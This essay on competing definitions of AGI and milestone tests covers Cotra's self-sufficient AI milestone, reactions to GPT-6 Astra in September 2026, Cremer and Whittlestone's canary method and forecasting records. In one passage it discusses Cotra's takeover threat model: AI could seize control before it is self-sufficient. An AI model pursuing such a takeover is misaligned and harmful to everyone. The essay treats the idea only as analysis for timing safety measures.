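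People who accept the same definition also apply it differently. Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. By September, an AI had run a San Francisco shop by itself, as described in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026). It fell behind on the rent, approved time off too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Many people also lose money running shops, so this is weak evidence about AI in general, but it is relevant to someone who judges AGI by the ability to do paid work.

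Anthropic calls its much more demanding endpoint "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's description of a system that would exceed the most capable humans and work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. An AI that did most jobs slightly better than the people who now do them would meet OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

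Cotra proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone because she would rather not argue about the word AGI. Such a population would consist of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, and it could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036.

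She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. The milestone also exposes disagreements. People with very different expectations can agree on a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks", but many people who say AGI is already here would find her ten-year forecast crazy.

The main objection is that the milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run a power station long before anyone lets it. Cotra considers this a strength, because she expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future. She concedes that there will probably be an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd jobs and nobody knows whether they are replaceable.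 Nobody can run the test, either. The milestone is also a poor warning sign because, as Cotra says, AI could perhaps take control while it still needed people for some physical work, so safety measures shouldn't wait for the milestone.

Cotra's milestone includes robots because keeping the power on requires physical work. Other people treat physical competence as part of general intelligence. The Wozniak coffee test is based on this idea, as is the psychologist Gary Marcus's proposal to test whether a machine can make a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Household work is a good test because it demands perception, planning and common sense together, in a place that nobody has prepared for the machine.

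One objection to testing an AI by having it make coffee in a stranger's kitchen is that a robot may fail because of its hands rather than its intelligence. Stephen Hawking couldn't have done it either, though he was clearly intelligent. One way to separate physical ability from intelligence is to let the AI direct a person who does only what it tells them. If the person still can't make the coffee, the problem is probably the AI's understanding. This would be a fair test of intelligence, but it wouldn't be useful to Cotra, because she cares as much about whether a suitable robot exists as about whether the AI knows what to do.

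### Different theories of intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, skill alone proves little, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chollet's condition for AGI, which is that it becomes impossible to create tests that are easy for humans but impossible for AI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, applied an informal version of this condition to Astra, telling Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

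One objection to Chollet is that learning efficiency matters less for a machine than for a person. A doctor who needed ten thousand years of reading to qualify might still be an excellent doctor, and software has to learn something only once because what it learns can be copied. Chollet's supporters can reply that new situations keep arising that the reading didn't cover. How often this happens in ordinary work is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot between jobs.

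Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years ago, distinguishes a system's generality from its level of ability. In Musser's account, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only within a narrow domain. The models' developers trained them only to predict the next word, but doing that well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities.

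People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language and general intelligence are separate in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that they are not so cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, later progress has only raised the level of a generality that these models already had, and we can't use a milestone such as a mathematical proof to date AGI's arrival. His position is consistent, but it makes the term AGI nearly useless for planning for the effects of better AI.

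The cognitive scorecards of Hendrycks and Google DeepMind are based on a third theory, that general intelligence consists of many separate faculties and a system needs all of them. People are the only working example of general intelligence, so it makes sense to test a machine on each thing people can do.

But the Hendrycks domains come from patterns in human test results, and machines needn't follow them. Someone who can do research mathematics can almost always remember last week's meeting, whereas GPT-5 was good at mathematics and couldn't. So a human profile is useful as a list of things to check, but one score predicts the others much less well for a machine than for a person. Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise the Knoxville workshop, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think people are the peak of intelligence.

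### Are today's methods enough?

Experts who agree on the endpoint and on what intelligence is can still choose different milestones, because they disagree about what current AI lacks. Those who think it mainly needs more computing power and steady engineering see a rising score as a sign that it is getting closer. Others think it lacks some essential ability, so they count only progress on that ability and discount other achievements, such as proving new theorems.

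Marcus has long held the second view. *Deep Learning* (2018) quotes his *New Yorker* article from five years earlier, in which he wrote that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge" of building intelligent machines. He said it had no way of representing causes and no obvious way of making logical inferences, and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling".

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to January 2023 and found that most systems completely lacked persistence, continual learning and the ability to make long, hierarchical plans. Persistence means having saved states and working coherently from one session to the next. Continual learning means taking in new information without losing the old. A hierarchical plan breaks a goal into parts and the parts into smaller parts.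 For example, moving house involves hiring a van, which involves finding a driving licence, and if the licence has expired, the whole plan may need to change.

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 people in 2019 and early 2020 to find out why experts disagree about which capabilities count. More than half worked in machine learning or computer science, and the others included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. In interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, she asked them about the limits of deep learning as a route to HLMI, which she defined as AI that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The questions were open and varied with the person's expertise. One was "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?"

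Cremer chose interviewees for the variety of their arguments, so the sample can't show how common any view was. Most of them lived near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco, 23 were white men, and Cremer did all the interviewing and sorting herself. She kept the speakers anonymous so that famous names wouldn't sway readers, and she did not judge who was right.

The interviewees named 40 limitations, which Cremer and Whittlestone list in *Canaries in Technology Mines* as abilities still to be achieved. Some are specific, such as grammar, answering questions about images, and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight). Others are broad, such as common sense, causal reasoning, continual learning, and learning from little data. Several of the limitations may be the same problem under different names, because Cremer kept each expert's own terms.

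Everyone agreed that deep learning was useful. The optimists thought that researchers might already have found all the basic insights, and that skills such as planning could emerge as developers scaled up existing methods. The pessimists expected to need new ideas, thought that the easy successes might soon run out, and often based their arguments on what they knew about animal minds. Both sides believed that their own view took better account of the uncertainty. Cremer traced much of the split to five open questions:

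- Do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- Does the way they generalise from training examples to new ones justify optimism?
- Can deep learning build compact models of what causes what, and does human-level AI need them?
- Will long-term, hierarchical planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- Does a system have to learn by acting on a complex real environment, and can deep learning support that?

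More than six years later, only some of the limitations on the list still hold. Grammar, reading comprehension, questions about images and mathematical reasoning are no longer serious obstacles. Leech and colleagues judged long tasks to be beyond most systems, but systems can now complete software tasks about a working week long. They rightly warned that many of their claims might be out of date within a year or two.

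The lack of continual learning has held up much better as a limitation. In January 2026 Cotra still listed learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the things AI agents do worse than people. Huxiu reports that Astra invents its own notation to cope with unfamiliar environments but discards it after the task, so it can't build on it in the next one.

This record favours the optimists, but less decisively than it might seem, because they claimed that existing methods would be enough and the methods have since changed. Developers trained models to reason at length before answering and gave them tools and notes. It is debatable whether these changes were the missing insight or more of the same. Khoja and Hiscott treat the first reasoning models as a breakthrough, while an optimist could call them ordinary engineering on top of deep learning. Cremer had already found that her interviewees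 couldn't agree on what deep learning meant, and unless people settle that beforehand, both sides can claim any success as support for their view.

### September 2026

Astra's release on 3 September brought these disagreements together. Each of the verdicts below comes with whatever standard the speaker gave for it.

| Who | Verdict | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | We are in the AGI era | None, though he stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer |
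| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AGI has arrived | None |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | It arrived years ago | An open-ended range of tasks |
| ARC Prize | Meaningful progress, but no claim of AGI | Learning any skill as efficiently as people do |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Sceptical | All human cognitive abilities |
| Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET | Not yet | Creativity, among other things |
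| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | Nobody can establish it | No definition is stable enough |

Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. That complaint makes more sense if he was waiting for AI to be creative than if he wanted it to match people, since matching a researcher of his standing is already difficult.

Brockman was vague about the date as well as the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing. In an interview that week, as Bu reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. According to Huxiu, two other OpenAI executives gave different answers. One expected AGI by the end of the year, and the other put progress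 toward it at 80%.

Huxiu's article also argues that the dispute itself shows AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would argue about a system that had really reached it. A system that met every definition might end the dispute, but the lack of one shows only that Astra fails the strictest definitions, not that those definitions are right.

Huang has a clear financial interest in saying that AGI has arrived, because his company makes the chips. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement of the year. The first rested on the popularity of AI agents. A different Huxiu article interprets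 his message as a story for investors, in which large amounts of computing power cause leaps in intelligence.

The announcement also didn't affect OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which no longer depended on AGI, so nobody was entitled to check Brockman's claim that the AGI era had begun. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

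A sceptic who has spent years saying that deep learning will fall short also has a reputation to protect. Deep learning researchers may be biased by their own history. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, from Normal Tech, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a community that worked through decades of scepticism and then succeeded. Its members now tend to dismiss any claim that something is impossible as uninformed, even when the subject is whether software can predict crime. Their past success is some evidence against a new objection, but how much depends on whether that objection resembles the old ones.

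This is a reason to ignore the announcements and ask for a test, as the AGI Society did, but it doesn't show that anyone was wrong about Astra.

### Astra against the proposed tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's Imitation Game, the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test, the ARC games and DeepMind's levels. The society found evidence on several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had tested Astra directly on the others.

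For two of the older tests, the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. It was written with hand-coded programs in mind, and it has become easy to pass because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces anything. By contrast, Astra can't attempt the coffee test alone because it has no body.

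The existing results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on a benchmark of very hard mathematics and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as closer to real office work. Someone who thinks intelligence is mainly reasoning will look at the mathematics score, while someone who cares about paid work will look at the AutomationBench score.

The society's comparison also includes a list that two people with opposite expectations drew up together. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out ten tasks and a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus bet that it wouldn't. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

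| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The best humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

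Marcus and Brundage chose the capabilities on the list partly to suit the bet. Marcus's earlier lists had included physical tasks, but the two left them out because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That is a sensible way to design a bet, but it means that an AI could meet the conditions without being able to do simple physical tasks.

The threshold is also higher than it looks, because only six tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts. An AI that does all six must still do at least two of the four that almost no person can do. One reader commented that books, screenplays and discoveries at prizewinning level are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that the terms favored Marcus. Marcus put up $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. Taken at face value, those odds are fair to Brundage only if he is about 91% sure of winning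 (20,000 / 22,000). In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

No one has a reason to run the tests in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI. Marcus and Brundage solved this problem by letting their judges count a task as done if it is feasible with modest resources, say a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. But this leaves a great deal to the judges, who have to decide whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar and whether the systems involved are general enough, since ten completely separate programs wouldn't count.

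Astra has made some of the tasks look much closer to being achieved. It plays unfamiliar ARC games with fewer actions than the median person, and it formalised OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Neither result settles whether Astra can do the corresponding task. The ARC games are small. For the mathematics task, Ernest Davis, who first framed it, and Daniel Litt, who had raised concerns about it, discussed requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. A system that succeeded on each paper 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance of passing. Judges could also debate at length whether the Navier–Stokes proof is a "paradigm-shifting" discovery, because it addresses a famous question but may not change how anyone thinks about fluids.

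### Giving up on AGI as a milestone

Johnson concludes that nobody can establish whether Astra is AGI, and some researchers drop the idea of AGI altogether for that reason. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI is a bad goal for AI research and describe six traps that it makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people who share the word think they are working toward the same thing when they aren't. Another is "generality debt", which means using a tool's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for. In a "goal lottery", people adopt a goal because of money or luck rather than merit, and the paper gives OpenAI's focus on economic value as an example. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also wary of Chollet's approach, because in practice an ARC test becomes another leaderboard for companies to climb.

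They admit that they can't rule out that better definitions would fix these problems. But they argue that AGI is popular as a goal because it promises a single vision for the field, whereas they want many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

This argument is stronger against AGI as a goal than against milestones on the way to it. "AI does the laundry in a stranger's house" is the kind of specific target that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for, and people can track it without believing in any final goal.

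Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that AGI isn't a milestone, because no threshold of ability brings sudden effects. The effects come as people and organisations learn to use the technology, which takes much longer than building it. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar argument. It proposes judging AI by its observed effect on the economy, especially on productivity growth, because any fixed list of tasks may omit work that we don't know we rely on. AI's effect will also depend on the tasks that are hardest for it. If it speeds up nine steps of a process but can't do the tenth, the tenth limits how fast the whole process can go.

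But economic results arrive late and are hard to interpret. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which firms that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, and a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below expectations. Both findings can be true, but together they don't give a simple answer. The case against thresholds is weakest for the dangers Cotra worries about, because slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers little protection if an AI company can use a new system internally on the day it finishes training.

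### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

Musser describes how people in the field have long redrawn the line between human and machine after every advance to keep the two apart. This looks like bad faith to outsiders, and they are sometimes right.

It was fair to change the standard after programs won at chess, because they won by mechanical search, and knowing this also helped people see what the programs still couldn't do. If someone dismisses Astra's mathematics as mere pattern-matching but won't say what pattern-matching prevents it from doing, we learn nothing about the test, because the same complaint could be made about any result.

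It also matters when people announce the new test. Marcus answered Huang in September 2026 by pointing to the ten tasks he had published 20 months before, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. His older list has fared less well. He once said that deep learning had no obvious way of making logical inferences, but AI systems now write proofs that computers can check. Marcus could reply that these systems are more than deep learning, which may be true, but that reply would be more convincing if he had said beforehand what would count as more than deep learning.

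Chollet's condition for AGI makes moving the goalposts part of the method. His team designs a test that people find easy and AI finds hard, and when AI eventually passes, they design another. The process is meant to end when they can't think of a new test, so it isn't evasion. But when that happens depends on how hard they try. A determined designer might always find one more odd puzzle that people solve at a glance and AI fails. That failure wouldn't necessarily show that AI lacks general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that people can't see.

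Companies also change the standard for AGI, usually to one that is easier for them to meet. OpenAI's charter judges AGI by performance across most paid work, but when Brockman explained why Astra mattered, he said that it could fill in forms and move through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. Those tasks are useful, but they are a small part of most people's jobs. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now raise the standard instead, using "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence or even consciousness, neither of which the researchers who popularised the term required.

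Some of the drift is nobody's fault. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that definitions of AGI blur as AGI gets nearer. When the Knoxville group met in 2009, it hardly mattered whether the goal was holding a job or making coffee, because no machine was close to either. The choice matters more now because AI improves at different abilities at different rates, so it can meet one definition well before another. In 2026 AI was proving new theorems while the AI-run shop in San Francisco fell behind on its rent.

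Huxiu reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that people won't find the turning point even afterwards. If he is right, people can't settle the argument by waiting, and anyone who wants a date for AGI will have to choose a definition in advance.

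## Does reaching one milestone bring the next one closer?

Reaching one AI milestone may not bring the next one closer, although the word "milestone" suggests points along a single road. Playing chess, translating a letter and folding a shirt could be stages of the same progress, or they could be unrelated achievements. If they are unrelated, a laboratory could achieve most of the milestones on a list and be no closer to the rest.

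### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this objection in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. He was answering the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who saw intelligence as a continuum with their own programs at the low end. They urged researchers to keep heading for the "milestone" of human ability, since nobody had shown that anything stood in the way. Dreyfus compared this to a man "hypnotized by the moon" inching up the last branches of a tree. The man gets nearer to the moon with each branch, but he can't reach it by climbing.

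Dreyfus's evidence was that AI projects kept starting well and then stalling. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years after researchers built the first mechanical dictionary. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel concluded that the field had solved many problems, but only the easiest ones. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a program that Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

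Dreyfus thought more of the same work wouldn't help, because intelligent activities come in different kinds. In his view, digital computers could handle simple association, such as looking up words, and simple formal systems, such as checkers. They would make little progress with complex formal systems, which include chess, Go and much of mathematics. They could not handle informal activities, such as using a natural language or recognising a distorted pattern.

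Digital computers now do all of these things, so Dreyfus was wrong about what the machines could do, but he has a better case about the methods. The translation programs of the 1960s did not grow into today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of text instead of following hand-written rules. Anyone who extrapolated from the mechanical dictionary was relying on a method that did not lead to the goal, even though other people later reached it another way.

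In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revived the argument under Bar-Hillel's name for it, the "first-step fallacy". People commit this fallacy when they see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area and assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI. She gives three examples of systems hailed as steps toward something bigger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She thinks the obstacle people keep overlooking is common sense.

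Of her three examples, only GPT-3 turned out to be a step toward later systems. It was an early member of the family that led to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI kept its basic method while adding others. Deep Blue couldn't apply its skill to any other problem, and Adams and colleagues noted that moving Watson into insurance would require significant reprogramming. All three had received similar praise, so the praise didn't help distinguish them. A better clue was that GPT-3 could attempt tasks its developers had never trained it for.

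### Easy for people, hard for machines

Even if AI progress follows a path, it may not be the one people expect. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get adult-level results from computers on intelligence tests, but very hard, and perhaps impossible, to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. His explanation was that animals have had about a billion years to evolve sensing and movement, so people do both without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it seems hard only because people haven't mastered it yet.

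If Moravec is right, milestones ordered from easy to hard for people are in roughly the reverse order for machines. But *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in the Normal Tech newsletter, points out that nobody has tested the claim, and argues that it comes from the choice of examples. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

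An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI, so human difficulty doesn't predict AI difficulty. But if researchers leave out the 200 tasks they find boring, which are those that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI, and Moravec's observation appears to hold without exception.

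This is a good objection to Moravec's observation as a general law, but a weaker objection to applying it to milestones, because people who write milestone lists also leave out the boring tasks. The essay's other example is a stronger objection. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. Most of the necessary ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Anyone who had relied on his observation to put vision near the end of a list would have been badly wrong, and the essay warns that people may be making the same mistake about robots.

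### One model, many milestones

The first-step objection is strongest when a separate program reaches each milestone. Adams and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the "big switch statement", in which a developer writes a narrow program for every task on a list and adds a switch to choose between them. Such a system could pass every test even if success on one task never helped with another.

General-purpose models make that picture less plausible, and one of their successes can bring another closer in two ways. The first ability may be a stepping stone that developers use to build the second. Or both abilities may have a common cause. Better training probably improves a model's mathematics and its programming together, so a new proof is a sign that better programming is on its way, even if the proof contributes nothing to it. Developers who hope to delay a dangerous ability would therefore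 succeed by holding back a stepping stone to it, but not by holding back an ability that only shares its cause.

Robotics offers some evidence that reaching one milestone can bring the next closer. According to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), language models now turn spoken requests into sequences of smaller actions for robots. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a broadly pretrained model. Some of these models extend ones first trained on images and text. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models trained for single tasks in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. After some extra training on each task, the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

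That is a direct but partial reply to Dreyfus. Work on one task now helps with others, but the harder tasks still need their own training data, and most demonstrations don't show a robot coping with new objects or rooms. For example, the company Physical Intelligence got a robot to unlock a door with a key, but didn't show it opening any other door.

### Why the Knoxville group refused to choose an order

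The researchers who met in Knoxville in 2009 placed their scenarios on a map of child development but declined to say which should come first. Some abilities looked simpler than others, but the participants' own projects tackled them in opposite orders. People working on deep learning or on robots that develop like children tended to start with seeing and moving and leave language and inference until later, while people working on logic found it more natural to start with language and inference. Any official order would have contradicted the approach of one of these groups. Adams and colleagues also doubted that a single competition could cover the whole roadmap, because its organisers would have to rank the tasks.

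This was diplomatic and turned out to be wise, because both of the orders people had in mind in 2009 would have been wrong. Deep learning became the dominant approach, and it mastered object recognition first, as its supporters expected. But language and mathematics came next, and skilled movement still lags behind them.

### How to find a canary

Cremer and Whittlestone don't assume a single path. They ask which milestones depend on which, and look for the ones that matter most to the others. They call these canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. Their method has three steps:

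1. **List the milestones.** Experts name the limits of current methods, and the organisers turn each limit into an ability still to be achieved.
2. **Draw the dependencies.** Experts draw an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow further progress on B. A study can use a stricter rule, under which an arrow means that B is impossible without A. Each expert can draw a map and then help to merge them, or the group can draw one together and vote where it can't agree.
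3. **Pick the canaries.** A milestone qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, meaning that there is no other way to reach something important. The experts decide how many arrows count as "many".

For example, to get early warning of election manipulation, Cremer and Whittlestone would interview people who run online political campaigns and ask what holds them back. If the campaigners say voters soon notice they are talking to a bot, the next question is which advances in language processing would fix that.

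They also tried the method on HLMI, using the limitations that Cremer's 25 interviewees had named. They found three candidate canaries:

- **Variable-binding representations.** The system represents things as separate parts that it can recombine, so that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same parts in different roles. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all rest on this.
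- **Flexible memory.** The system can store, recognise and reuse what it knows. This would open the way to continual learning and to revising old conclusions when new information arrives.
- **Positing unobservables.** The system can use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or someone's intention. In their map this depends on handling abstract concepts, and reasoning about causes depends on it in turn.

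The interviewees named the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map, including its arrows, themselves. They call it "far from definitive", so it would be a mistake to cite the three canaries as the view of 25 experts. They consider debate about the arrows among a varied group the most valuable part of the method, but no such debate took place.

### A map with six milestones

The invented map below shows how the method works and how fragile its result can be. The last milestone is a robot that can run a household. The third column gives the number of later milestones that depend on each one, directly or indirectly. The fourth column gives the same number with one arrow added to the map.

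| Milestone | Arrows lead to | Later milestones | After one more arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Learning on the job; planning a month ahead | 3 | 3 |
| Seeing in clutter | Skilled hands | 2 | 5 |
| Learning on the job | Running a household | 1 | 1 |
| Skilled hands | Running a household | 1 | 1 |
| Planning a month ahead | None | 0 | 0 |
| Running a household | None | 0 | 0 |

Lasting memory is the canary at first, because three of the other five milestones depend on it. Then a psychologist points out that a robot can't build up useful memories of a home unless it recognises the same objects from one day to the next, so the group adds an arrow from seeing in clutter to lasting memory. All five other milestones now depend on seeing in clutter, which becomes the canary. (If the group counts only direct arrows, the two milestones tie at two each.) The group would now watch for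 advances in vision instead of memory, and if machines already see well enough, it should already have had its warning.

A milestone's importance also depends on what an arrow means. The skilled hands milestone looks unimportant by arrow count because only one arrow leads out of it. But under the strict rule, no robot can run a household without skilled hands, so the milestone is a bottleneck. Under the looser rule, a robot that learns quickly might manage with clumsy grippers.

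Six milestones allow 30 arrows between them, and this map uses five. Cremer's interviewees named 40 limitations, which would allow 1,560 arrows. A group that judged each possible arrow correctly 95% of the time would still make about 78 mistakes. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that later research will add arrows and create new canaries. They would rather watch too many milestones than miss one, which seems right as long as watching them takes little effort.

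### The map against events

Cremer and Whittlestone first published their map in February 2021, so we can now compare it with more than five years of progress. If AI achieves B while still lacking A, then A wasn't necessary for B. But if A comes first, that doesn't show that B depended on it.

Of the three milestones, flexible memory has best matched what the map predicted. Models are still weak at it, and continual learning, which was supposed to depend on it, hasn't been achieved either. This makes flexible memory the milestone most worth watching now.

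Variable binding is harder to judge. AI learned grammar and mathematical reasoning, but nobody announced beforehand that it could bind variables, because there was no agreed test for that. Models may have picked up the ability along the way, or they may not have needed it. Either way, variable binding was no advance sign of the other two abilities. Positing unobservables is similarly hard to judge, although Astra arguably did something like it when it worked out the hidden goals of ARC games.

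A canary also has to come early enough to be useful, and Cremer and Whittlestone admit that their method assumes a delay between milestones. General-purpose models can eliminate that delay, since a single release may improve many abilities at once. For example, the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from GPT-5.5 to Astra had few intermediate steps to observe.

Some researchers have proposed a different dependency, from the body to the mind. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people's abstract concepts grow out of physical experience, and considers it a mistake to treat intelligence as something that happens only in the brain. If machines had to follow the same route, competent robots should have come before research mathematics. Instead, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture without a body, while robots had got only this far by February 2026, according to Rivière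 and Denain:

| Task | State of the art |
|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use, with over 99% reliability |
| Delivering food | In commercial use in small areas |
| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab: 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab, though often not on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Robots have done parts of the job, but none has done all of it |
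| Cooking simple meals | Fragments only |

Progress since then has been modest. In August, experts told CBS News that wide adoption of humanoid robots in homes was still years away (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*). In December, Maxam (2026) reported that the start-up Tau Robotics was sending robots to clean selected customers' homes for $30 an hour (*San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). A person steers each robot from a central location, with help from AI.

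So AI didn't need a body to do mathematics, but Mitchell could still be right that it needs one for common sense, which writing a proof doesn't test.

### Old lists, out of order

Dreyfus's classification works as an old milestone list, because he judged how far digital computers would get with each activity.

| Activity | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | When machines managed it |
|---|---|---|
| Champion-level chess | Little headway | 1997 |
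| Recognising varied patterns | Out of reach | About 2012, for objects in photographs |
| Champion-level Go | Little headway | 2016 |
| Translating natural language | Out of reach | By 2021, between hundreds of languages |
| Proving theorems where no mechanical procedure exists | Little headway | By 2026, for open research questions |

Machines recognised objects, which he thought impossible for them, before they mastered Go. They also became good at translation before they began settling open questions in mathematics.

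Simon's 1957 list went wrong in another way. He expected that within ten years a computer would become chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that psychological theories would take the form of programs. Chess took 40 years, and AI has advanced even though most theories in psychology still aren't programs.

The Knoxville map is the clearest case, because it was laid out to follow a child's development. Adams and colleagues point out that most ten-year-olds could pass the coffee test after a week of practice, and high-school work comes several years later. AI progressed in a different order, getting perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad while robots still couldn't clean a kitchen from start to finish.

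Moravec would have expected that result, but his observation doesn't explain why robots can now cross a city but not cook pasta, since people find both fairly easy. Rivière and Denain explain this better by arguing that robots succeed where their surroundings are controlled or forgiving. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Mathematics is similarly controlled, since its rules are fixed and a computer can check each attempt. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes the same distinction between closed and open tasks, and suggests that AI may struggle with legal reasoning because nobody can quickly grade millions of legal arguments.

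The order also depends on what people choose to work on. Companies have spent heavily on language models, which can learn from existing text, whereas robot developers often have to collect their own data. With different priorities, AI might have mastered laundry before the Olympiad. Whether developers are working on a milestone, whether they can check the results quickly, and how much harm a mistake would do are therefore probably better guides to what comes next than the milestone's place on a list.

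## How accurate have forecasts of milestones been?

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 40. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that machines might need ten more years to beat the top players, and they did it in two.

People remember guesses like these because they were so wrong, so the guesses are a poor guide to how accurate forecasters usually are. A fair test requires forecasters to commit to many predictions in advance and someone to grade all of them, including the dull ones. Since 2016 several groups have run such tests on AI forecasts.

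### What AI researchers expected

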